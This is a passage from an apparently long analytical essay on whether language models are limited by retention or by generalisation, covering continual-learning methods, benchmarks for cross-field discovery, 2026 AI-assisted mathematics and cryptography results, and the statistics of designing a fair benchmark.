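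Another setting used monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of three updates contained 500 changed facts, and the study tested whether the model could learn them without getting worse on unchanged facts. GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 at the last update, though it may have been helped by its optimiser receiving rewards on validation questions about changed facts. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, compared with a fall from about 0.30 to 0.15 for self-distillation.

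That damage disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many of the "changes" had been edits to formatting or lists. One example gives Buenos Aires as São Paulo's twin city, although a city can have many twins. On the cleaned data, self-distillation didn't learn the changes, but it didn't harm the other facts either. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, reached about 0.22 on the changes in the last update without affecting unchanged facts. SDPO also reached 0.22, up from 0.17 without training.

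In a third setting, the model was given companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, where guessing gives 50%. But each year had only 50 test reports, so a single year's score has a standard error of about 7 points. A model that had learned to predict "up" more often would also score well in a year when most shares rose.

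In the last setting, which is closest to office work, an agent in a copy of Gmail carries out chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular email. With a playbook of advice from earlier attempts, Qwen-32B's success on three-step chains rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. The smaller Qwen-8B failed every chain of three or more steps without training. After training on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step chains, 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains. Both methods helped, but the models and the material they learned from differed, so we can't tell from these results whether notes or changes to the weights work better.

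The lower success rate on longer chains is also poor evidence that a longer history hurts performance, because an agent that gets each step right three times out of four will usually fail a ten-step task even with a perfect memory. If every step had the same independent chance of success, the trained model's results would imply a success rate per step of about 74% on three-step chains, 72% on five-step chains and 76% on ten-step chains.

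The study concludes that different kinds of change need different kinds of update, and that prompts alone aren't enough in most settings. The first conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for the second is weaker because it comes from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Such a model may be unusually bad at using notes.

### Using a new fact without a reminder

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (ICML 2026) presents ImprintBench, a benchmark that tests six uses of new information. Its questions are generated automatically from news events, changes to open-source software and users' changing preferences, so testers can refresh the benchmark when the material becomes old.

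The client from the earlier sections can illustrate all six:

| What the question tests | An example with the client |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Which date format does the client want? |
| Update over time | Which format does it want now, after changing its mind in June? |
| Indirect reference | Which rules apply to the office that Dana Reyes runs? |
| Combination with older knowledge | When are both offices open, given the time difference between London and Chicago? |
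| Unprompted relevance | Arrange a call, with no mention of time zones |
| Limits of knowledge | Which paper size does the client prefer, if it has never said? |

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* reports that systems that retrieve stored text and systems that train on it share some failures. This suggests that moving information into the weights doesn't by itself make a model use it well. The question about arranging a call is the hardest for a system that searches its notes, because nothing in the request resembles the note about ambiguous dates. Knowledge in the weights needs no search, so if training has an advantage, it should appear on this kind of question.

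### Letting the model with notes teach the model without them

Self-distillation trains a model's weights so that it can do without an example what it can already do with one in its context. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and a worked example of a good answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer. At each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities with those the teacher gives at the same point, and updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

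For a question $x$, an example $c$ and a student's answer $y$, the method tries to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\pi$ the teacher's. The expression is zero when the two agree. In practice, a version with the comparison reversed worked best.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy an expert's words, which may be very unlike its own. Here, the student trains on its own answers, and the teacher is the same model with extra text in its context. On a tool-use task, the teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers. Earlier work by Shenfeld found that a larger divergence predicts more forgetting.

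When a 7-billion-weight model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence, self-distillation let it add each skill while keeping the others. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next. Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. These are the percentages of correct answers:

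| | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Training on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, correct article in the context | 91 | 100 |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025 without naming a disaster. On these questions, self-distillation worked almost as well as giving the model the correct article, but never better. This shows that a model can use a fact in its weights even when a question doesn't repeat the original wording. For facts like these, the advantage of changing the weights is that nobody has to find the article again.

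Self-distillation is also limited by what the model can learn from its context. A 3-billion-weight model was too weak to teach itself well, and self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. On the science questions, self-distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4 points with the 7-billion model and by 7 points with a 14-billion model. If Byrnes is right that a model can't understand linear algebra from a textbook in its context, then the teacher will have little to pass on.

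The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Students also sometimes began answers with "Based on the text...", although they had no text, because they learned from a teacher that did. The method still causes some forgetting. In these experiments someone also had to supply expert examples or prepare questions, and a client's scattered corrections would be harder to use.

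Two later papers refine or explain the idea. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that the original method favours new learning over stability because it pulls the student all the way to the teacher, and adds a way to limit the pull. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation in which self-distillation makes local changes, while ordinary fine-tuning overwrites the model's own ways of reaching an answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) independently proposed a similar method in the same month as Shenfeld and colleagues. It applies the method to tasks with checkable results and reports a better balance between learning and forgetting than with GRPO.

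### Changing only a few memory slots

Another way to limit forgetting is to change very little of the model. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-weight model with a pool of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up a few slots that match what it is reading and blends their contents into its calculation.

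When a new fact arrives, the training program counts how often the model uses each slot while reading it. Some of those slots also help with grammar or other general knowledge, so changing them would do damage. The program therefore compares the counts with 1,000 batches of ordinary text and gives slot $i$ the score

$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} \cdot \log \frac{1001}{n_i + 1}$$

where $c_i$ is how often the new material used the slot and $n_i$ is the number of ordinary batches that used it. A slot that appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero, since $\log 1 = 0$. The program then trains only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them for single facts, and leaves everything else in the model unchanged.

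One of the facts was that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. Different phrasings of this fact and the question about it shared 169 slots. Training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 facts and measured how far its score fell on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. The score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, by 71% with a LoRA adapter, and by 11% with the sparse method. With the sparse method, the model learned at least as many of the new facts as with the other two, and it still forgot less when all three used the same training algorithm.

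So far, the method has been shown to work only for learning facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up in a document is the natural solution today. They hope to extend it to learning from mistakes, as a programming agent would need to do, but a lesson about how to plan a project may not fit in 25 memory slots. The method also needs a model that has such slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to already pretrained models and again reports little forgetting.

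SEAL, from researchers at MIT in 2025, has a model write its own training material and rewards it when training on that material improves its answers. The model still lost earlier knowledge as updates accumulated. Google's Nested Learning, from the same year, treats a model as several learning processes that run at different speeds, so some parts change often and others rarely.

### A model that edited itself

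In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), the 27-billion-weight model mentioned earlier changed its own weights without training. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. The software blocked the calculations that training uses, so the model had to reason about what to change.

In the main experiment, the model withdrew its edits in five of eight sessions and submitted an edit in each of the other three. The best edit came from the eighth session and raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens.

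The original model often repeated itself until it reached the 16,384-token limit. In one answer, it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The edit therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to finish its answers more than its mathematics. Software that detected and stopped the repetition might have achieved some of the same gain, so it would be a useful comparison.

The model's edits didn't build on one another, because every session began from the original weights. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose with every edit the model submitted, but three unrelated improvements would arrive in rising order by chance one time in six. *Self-WSP* (2026), another preprint from November, is better suited to testing continual learning. A much smaller model proposes an edit, and if the software adopts it, the edited model makes the next proposal, so both improvements and damage could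 accumulate.

### What products do now

Products mostly rely on notes, for example in the memory features of ChatGPT and Claude. *MemoryBench* (2025) tested whether memory systems could learn from simulated users' feedback, and found that they did not use it effectively or efficiently. Real users might give different feedback, but on Snorkel AI's professional tasks, dedicated memory software also did no better overall than leaving the history in the context.

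Cursor and Trajectory change the weights by retraining on users' feedback. Weights that all users share are poorly suited to storing one client's preferences. Separate weights for each client would solve that problem, but the company would have to train, test and store every set.

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that nothing connects what a model learns in its context with what is stored in its weights. Self-distillation might connect the two. An assistant could work from notes during the day and train on the useful ones overnight, but somebody would have to decide which corrections to make permanent.

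### Making the comparison fair

A tester comparing notes with weight changes should start both systems with the same raw material, because the form of the training material can greatly affect accuracy. On the disaster questions, training on the articles gave 9% accuracy, and training on questions made from them gave 80%. If a person or a stronger model prepares the training questions, the notes system should be able to read them too.

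The computing budget should cover the whole period of use. It includes training and any data preparation for changes to the weights, and writing the notes and rereading them for every task. The tester should report results after 100 letters and again after 10,000, because the method that uses less computation may not be the same at both points.

Both systems should also be tested on old skills after every update, since GEPA's finance score shows that a changed prompt can hurt performance even when the weights stay the same. The tester should compare the answers question by question, as Harmon and colleagues did. Each method should also get its normal protections, such as separate files for separate clients in a notes system, and separate adapters or replay of old material in a weights system.

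Finally, the tester should include a run with exactly the right notes in the context. If the trained model only matches that run, as it did on the disaster questions, training has solved the problem of storing and finding information. If the trained model does better, including on tasks whose concepts were missing from the original training, Byrnes is probably right that some learning has to happen in the weights.

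## Testing for new ideas that combine distant fields

The ability to connect distant fields is much harder to test than memory or rule-learning, because nobody already knows the answers. In 2023 Patel asked Dario Amodei why models that had memorised nearly everything people know hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice when two separate findings suggested a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) quotes this question. The post's author had joked in 2023 that models had probably made such discoveries and nobody had asked for them. By February 2025 the author was less sure, and Patel still hadn't heard a good answer.

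Both sides of the dispute can cite the puzzle as evidence. A model can't build on insights it doesn't retain, but it may also fail to recognise a connection between fields because it generalises badly.

### Why a model might miss a link

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern offers two explanations. One is that a model's weights are frozen, so it can't learn from its own ideas. Gwern compares the model to a person who can't form new memories, and knows of no one with that condition who has produced major new work. This is weak evidence, because the condition is rare and few people who have it were researchers beforehand.

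Gwern's other explanation is that a model thinks only when prompted. People's minds keep working in the background, and a pun or a solution may surface years after they last thought about the subject. He suggests a "day-dreaming loop" to imitate this. Software picks two facts at random and prompts a model to find a connection that isn't obvious. It then uses a second prompt to score the connection for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas go back into the store of facts, where they can combine with a third fact later, so the software never has to try more than two at a time.

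The number of pairs is the main difficulty. A store of $n$ facts contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, which is about 5 billion for 100,000 facts. At a tenth of a cent per pair, one pass would cost $5 million. Gwern guesses that a good system of this kind might cost a hundred times as much per task as the model alone, and few users would pay that for an occasional insight.

The critic also has to be extremely accurate. Suppose one pair in a million contains a valuable link, and the critic accepts 90% of the valuable ideas and only 0.1% of the worthless ones. It would accept 4,500 good ideas and 5 million bad ones from the 5 billion pairs, leaving over a thousand ideas to check for each good one. That is manageable where a computer can do the checking, as in much of mathematics, but in medicine each check might require a clinical trial.

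Weak generalisation would be a more serious fault than a lack of spare time. A model that generalises weakly would miss the link between two facts that share a structure but no words, even with both in its context, so daydreaming wouldn't help it much.

Patel's premise may also be out of date. When Gwern wrote his essay, he could still describe the absence of breakthroughs as a puzzle, although a discussion of it on the forum LessWrong, also titled *LLM Daydreaming*, included a report of a model that had worked out a step in making a chemical. Much stronger evidence against the premise appeared in 2026.

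### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the most thoroughly checked result. The programming language Lean lets a computer check each step of a proof, but a correct proof may still prove the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different languages, accepted the proof. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

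Whether Claude connected distant ideas is a separate question. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which behave like whole numbers in some ways but are easier to handle. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on counting how many times a function equals zero at the same point. This involves differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. The new proof gets a similar effect from a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. It therefore draws on Fourier analysis and several branches of number theory. Mathematicians already knew these fields were related, though few people have mastered them all.

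Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's letter at length, and the letter also describes who did what. Alpöge had the two of them combine "two quite different ideas" in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then went far ahead of him. For example, it suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a sum over primes of length $X$. So Alpöge seems to have chosen the connection, and Claude did much of the development. This is one person's account, and he works for Anthropic, but he had little reason to play down Claude's part.

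The proof also complicates the idea that frozen models can't accumulate insights. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result on Stepanov determinants that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so OpenAI's model probably helped Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages. Published papers, those pages and Alpöge's own memory could carry an insight from one session to the next without any change to Claude's weights.

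OpenAI's announcement that day was part of a larger release, which Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* puts at 722 mathematical manuscripts. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that those without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how many discoveries the model made, and it does not show how far apart the combined ideas were.

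Later that month, OpenAI said its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve a problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether a set of true-or-false values can satisfy a list of conditions, each with three parts. OpenAI says the model found a faster method on 16 October and that Lean confirmed it a day later. Three outside specialists agreed to examine it, including two who had helped formulate the hypothesis, but they warned that their involvement wasn't a certification. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still called the refutation a claim.

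*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound. Szeider also calculated that the method is no better than trying every possibility on any problem that fits in a computer's memory. The discovery, if it holds, is theoretical, but it has already been useful in another field, cryptography, where researchers know of new attacks that build on it.

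Other results from the same day involved more closely related ideas. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results* reports a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which would also settle the Kakeya and restriction conjectures. All three belong to harmonic analysis, and specialists already knew how they were connected.

A proof about quantum computing is a clearer example of a model working from a link that people had already made. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones, and they turned part of the question into a conjecture about polynomials. It says roughly that if a simple polynomial's value varies enough, at least one of its inputs must have a large influence on it. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*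 (2026) reports that a system from the company Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture within three days. The proof extends earlier work by three mathematicians and uses determinants to pair up inputs. Lean has checked it, but it hasn't been peer reviewed.

The best candidate for an idea that carries over between fields comes from late November, when OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined polynomials cannot be calculated efficiently. The next day OpenAI published nine more papers, including a claimed answer to how fast large tables of numbers can be multiplied. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the new results use a common framework from the geometry of tensors, which are tables with any number of dimensions.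 A framework that solves several problems is more valuable than a single answer, but mathematicians had been applying geometry to these problems for decades, so this one may be a much better version of a familiar connection. Three independent checkers have accepted Anthropic's proof, but there is no record yet of a full review by human mathematicians.

### AI and the cryptography warnings

On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies didn't name the systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who see no evidence that AI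 has cracked modern encryption. AI models probably contributed to the discoveries, since the statement is about what the latest models can do, but the details aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how original the ideas were.

Anthropic did publish some of its findings two days earlier. They concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie several new encryption standards. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the company credits unreleased Claude models. The main result is a method for future quantum computers whose running time on certain lattice problems grows roughly as

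$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

where $n$ measures the size of each structured part of the lattice. That is much slower growth than cryptographers had expected. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations even against the smallest of the standards. It gets its advantage from the algebraic structure that makes those lattices efficient. The attack therefore combines quantum computing with algebra, two subjects that anyone studying these standards already has to know.

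CIRG separately mentions the attacks that use the refuted hypothesis about 3-SAT. These attacks apply a result from logic to cryptography, which is a longer step, but it isn't clear whether a person or a model made the connection.

In July, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages, and there is a better record of how the model found this one. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that the attack roughly halves the scheme's security, measured in bits, and that working code broke a weakened version in a few hours. Claude Mythos had extended well-known tools that specialists hadn't applied thoroughly enough. The attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. Anthropic's staff appear to have told the model to find something and kept it working until it did.

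This supports Gwern's explanation about search. The tools were already available to everyone, and the model succeeded after somebody paid for a long effort. The model had a definite target, though, while a daydreaming system would have to find its own.

In nearly all these cases, people had chosen the problem, often decades earlier, and a computer could check the answer. There is less evidence outside such cases. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models may do better. Anthropic (2026) argued in a February research roundup that AI evaluation will have to move towards finding out which problems are worth solving.

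Patel's premise is now false, at least in mathematics and cryptography. A narrower version of his question remains open, because none of these results clearly shows a model noticing, without direction, a useful link between fields that nobody had connected.

### Models that stop at a date

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on physics from before general relativity and seeing whether it arrives at the theory. General relativity suits this test because Einstein needed an idea from a distant field, the geometry of curved spaces. Mathematicians had studied these spaces for half a century before his friend Marcel Grossmann, a geometer, showed him in 1912 that he needed their work.

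To see whether a model can come up with general relativity, the tester could ask it what is wrong with current physics, ask it for a theory of gravity that fits Einstein's earlier work on light and motion, or suggest curved geometry and ask it to work out the consequences. A model that succeeds only with the last prompt can develop the link between gravity and geometry but couldn't find it on its own.

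She must then check that the model hasn't copied an old answer. Astronomers in 1900 knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and explaining this was an early success for general relativity. But in 1898 Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, had used a faulty argument to derive a formula that gives the same number, and published it. A model could copy that formula from its training text.

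The bending of starlight is a better check. In general relativity, light that grazes the Sun bends by

$$\frac{4GM}{c^2R}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ and $R$ are the Sun's mass and radius, and $c$ is the speed of light. This comes to about 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's theory gives half as much, and an astronomer had published that calculation over a century before Einstein. A model that reached 1.75 would need something its library didn't contain.

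Failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1915 than companies now use for training, so the model might just be a poor one. It should first have to pass an ordinary physics exam from the period, because if it can't, we would learn very little from its failure to invent general relativity. Later material can also slip into the training data through a modern preface to an old book or a wrongly dated scan. The tester can check for this by asking the model about events after the cutoff, such as who won the First World War.

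Testing a model on one famous theory also gives only a single case, chosen because the theory turned out to be right. A better test would use a hundred later discoveries of varying difficulty. For models already released, these would be findings published after training ended, and the model would have no web access. Even then, a preprint or conference talk may have revealed the idea before its official publication.

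The number of answers has to be limited too. If each guess has an independent chance $p$ of matching a later discovery, the chance of at least one match in $k$ guesses is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each idea had a 1% chance of matching, a model that offered 300 would have a 95% chance of at least one match. The tester could ask the model for its five best ideas in order, and find out how often five guesses by a specialist of the period would have succeeded.

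### Pairs with a hidden link

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found the kind of connection Patel had in mind. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go white and numb in the cold, tend to have thicker blood. The two groups of researchers didn't cite each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients.

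Today's models were trained on text about Swanson's work, so this pair is useful only for testing a model trained on text from before 1986. For other models, the tester could write two small libraries, one about an imaginary crop disease and one about an imaginary industrial dye. A single useful conclusion would require one fact from each library, and the two facts would describe the same process in different vocabulary. Half the pairs of libraries should contain no link, to catch systems that report connections where none exist.

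She would run each pair with three levels of help. In the open condition, she gives the system many libraries and asks for useful ideas. In the paired condition, she tells it which two libraries to compare. In the named condition, she also tells it the link, for instance that the dye blocks the process by which the disease spreads, but it still has to work out a treatment and a way to test it.

If a system develops a share $d$ of the named links and a share $o$ of the links in the open condition, then it finds approximately

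$$\frac{o}{d}$$

of the links. Suppose one system scores 6% in the open condition and 60% when the links are named. It finds about a tenth of them and develops most of what it finds. Another also scores 6% in the open condition, but only 8% with the links named. It finds about three-quarters of them and can hardly do anything with them. The estimate assumes that links are equally easy to develop whether or not they are easy to find, which the tester can check by also recording every link that the system mentions but fails to develop.

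The paired condition separates a failure to search from a failure to see. The remaining explanations need further runs, all with the same computing budget:

| Explanation for missed discoveries | What the tester changes | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No time spent searching | Makes the system go through pairs of facts at random, as Gwern proposes | It finds many more links than when it answers the open request directly |
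| No accumulation of insight | Keeps the accepted ideas in one run and deletes them in another | The system that keeps them finds more of the later links |
| Weak generalisation | Gives it the right pair, once in shared vocabulary and once in different vocabulary | It sees the link only when the words match |
| Poor judgement | Mixes its good ideas with its bad ones and asks it to choose | It discards links that it had already found |

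Some of the hidden links should depend on earlier ones, because otherwise the tester cannot measure accumulation. The tester should also include pairs from neighbouring fields. On the available evidence, a system that does well on these and badly on distant pairs would resemble the models of 2026.

### When finding a paper looks like having an idea

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that it is new. At an event that OpenAI (2026) hosted in March, the mathematician Terence Tao and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed literature search as one way AI was already helping mathematicians. But if a model finds the answer in an obscure paper and presents it without the citation, a reader may mistake it for a new idea.

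Swanson's method suggests counting a link as a discovery when two papers each state half of it and nobody has put the halves together, even though every fact was already in print. If a single paper states the whole link, a system that reports it has only done a search.

In September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the important idea may have come from the people using the model. A benchmark should therefore keep a record of everything the model read, including its users' messages and the pages it retrieved, so judges can see what it started with.

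A failed search for earlier work is weaker evidence of novelty than it seems. In the chemistry case from the LessWrong discussion, people searched online and asked around but found nothing about the step the model had proposed. The step might still have been in the model's training data, in a document that search engines don't index or under another name. Specialists also disagree about whether work is new. Zvi mentions an OpenAI paper that may have built new mathematical theory instead of only solving a known problem, but a dispute about what it should have cited casts doubt on this.

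The tester needs a judge from each of the two fields that an idea links, because something familiar in one field can look brilliant to someone from the other. The judges should search for earlier work themselves and record the closest match they find. They should also judge some ideas from human researchers, without knowing which ones those are, so that the tester can see how strictly they mark.

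Judges should score truth, novelty and value separately. The HAWK attack was correct and valuable although its ingredients were old, while combining two random facts often produces an idea that is new but worthless. Judges should also compare the reasoning as well as the conclusion, because if every idea with a precursor were disqualified, Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit would count as a copy of Gerber's.

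## Assembling the benchmark and reaching a verdict

Because the test for new ideas depends on judges, the tester has good reason to report the hidden links separately and base her main verdict on tasks that a program can mark. Human specialists disagree with one another, and so do AI judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that disagreements among AI judges add an error that no number of extra items can remove. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) attributes 44% of the uncertainty in a safety benchmark's score to the choice of AI judge.

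### The protocol

The unit of the benchmark is the task family, a set of tasks that share the same hidden rules. Letters to the client with offices in London and Chicago form one family, however many there are. Other families might come from a laboratory that labels its slides in an odd way, or a warehouse with its own system for returns. The dispute is about work in general, so the families should be as varied as is practical.

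She then sets the transfer distances. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests three levels: a near copy of the original task, an unseen variant of it, and a different task that shares its structure. For this client, these could be another letter, a spreadsheet in French, and the engineering drawing for builders in two countries. She writes down what the tasks in each family share, removes duplicates, and asks people who haven't seen any results to check the order. If she set the distances after seeing the results, she could end up labelling whatever the models got wrong as "far".

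The tester runs every model through the five conditions on every family, with the same harness, tools and computing budget. Each model also gets the padded runs and the extra run, in which it receives the rules in one session and the tasks in the next. The tester should finish within a few days, because a company may change a model without announcing it.

The human data has to follow the same rules. H comes from people who work from the full rule sheet, with the same files and tools as the model. Other people should do the tasks straight after reading the drafts, as in R, or the next morning with their own notes, as in M. If they also lost 25 points overnight, Alder's retention gap would be no worse than theirs. People can't completely forget their previous thoughts, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, so each condition needs different people for the same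 task family.

Finally, the tester publishes her plan before running anything, as *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends. The plan should include the marking scheme, the reasons for excluding a run and the decision rule, but the tasks stay secret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds two precautions. One is to decide in advance how small a difference counts as no difference. The other is to compare a model with itself, because if two sets of R runs differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the set-up.

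### How many task families

To measure the retention gap, the tester subtracts M from R within each family and averages the differences. Pairing the scores in this way removes much of the variation that arises because some families are harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions such a comparison needs. Applied to families, it becomes

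$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences across families and $\delta$ is the smallest average difference she wants to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. If scores run from 0 to 1, $s$ is 0.4 and $\delta$ is 0.10, then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.4^2}{0.10^2} \approx 126$$

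With only 20 families, the smallest difference she could reliably detect would be about 0.25, so she would miss a 15-point retention gap more often than not. With six families, the number of series in Continual Learning Bench, that minimum would be about 0.46.

The value of 0.4 for $s$ is an assumption. She should check it with a pilot of perhaps 30 families, because halving $s$ would cut the required number of families to 32.

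### Why more runs are not more families

It is much cheaper to run 20 families ten times each than to write 200. But the differences vary for two reasons. Memory really does matter more in some families than in others, and the same system also does better on some runs than on others. If $\omega^2$ is the variance between families and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs, then with $K$ runs per family

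$$s^2 = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Running each family more times shrinks only the second term, the variance between runs. Suppose the total of 0.16 consists of 0.10 between families and 0.06 between runs. Ten runs of each of the 20 families would lower the smallest detectable difference from 0.25 to 0.20, and further runs would hardly lower it. To detect a difference of 0.10, the tester would need at least 79 families, no matter how many times she ran each one.

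Some repetition is still worthwhile. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the variation between runs was usually larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over several runs cut the smallest detectable difference in a paired comparison from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. But HumanEval's problems are all of one kind, and the benefit of memory differs enormously between kinds of work. Messing found the opposite when estimating scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty, and asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a better use of the same budget. The pilot should therefore measure variation both between runs and between questions.

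Extra letters for the same client have a similar weakness. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34.

Snorkel AI's published interval for Sonnet 4.6's average gain on Continual Learning Bench is about 7 points wide, but it reflects only the variation expected from running the same six series again. For a new kind of work, the variation between series matters more, and Sonnet's gains ranged from 3% to 71%. Applied to those six gains, the usual formula gives an interval from about 0% to 51%, which is about seven times as wide, though six series are too few for this to be more than a rough figure.

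Pairing helps even with only six series. Sonnet gained more than Opus 4.7 in five of them, and its average gain across all six was 6 points larger. The same formula gives a range of about 1 to 11 points for that difference. We can therefore be more confident about which model gained more than about how much either would gain elsewhere.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls these two quantities benchmark accuracy, for a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy, for the wider population of similar questions. The dispute is about generalised accuracy. To estimate its uncertainty, the tester can copy the method that METR (2026) uses for time horizons. A program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks from those families and attempts at those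 tasks. It does this thousands of times and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results gives the interval, which can be very wide. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

### The decision rule

A system is retention-limited if its retention gap is larger than its application and induction gaps together, and generalisation-limited if the reverse is true. Those last two gaps add up to H − R, so the rule depends on

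$$D = (R - M) - (H - R) = 2R - M - H$$

F has dropped out, so it doesn't affect the verdict, though a developer can still use it to decide whether to work on application or induction. D is positive when R is closer to H than to M. This means a system is retention-limited if perfect retention would close more than half the gap between its present score and a skilled person's.

| 95% interval for D | Verdict |
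|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Retention-limited |
| Entirely below zero | Generalisation-limited |
| Includes zero and stays within 10 points of it | Mixed |
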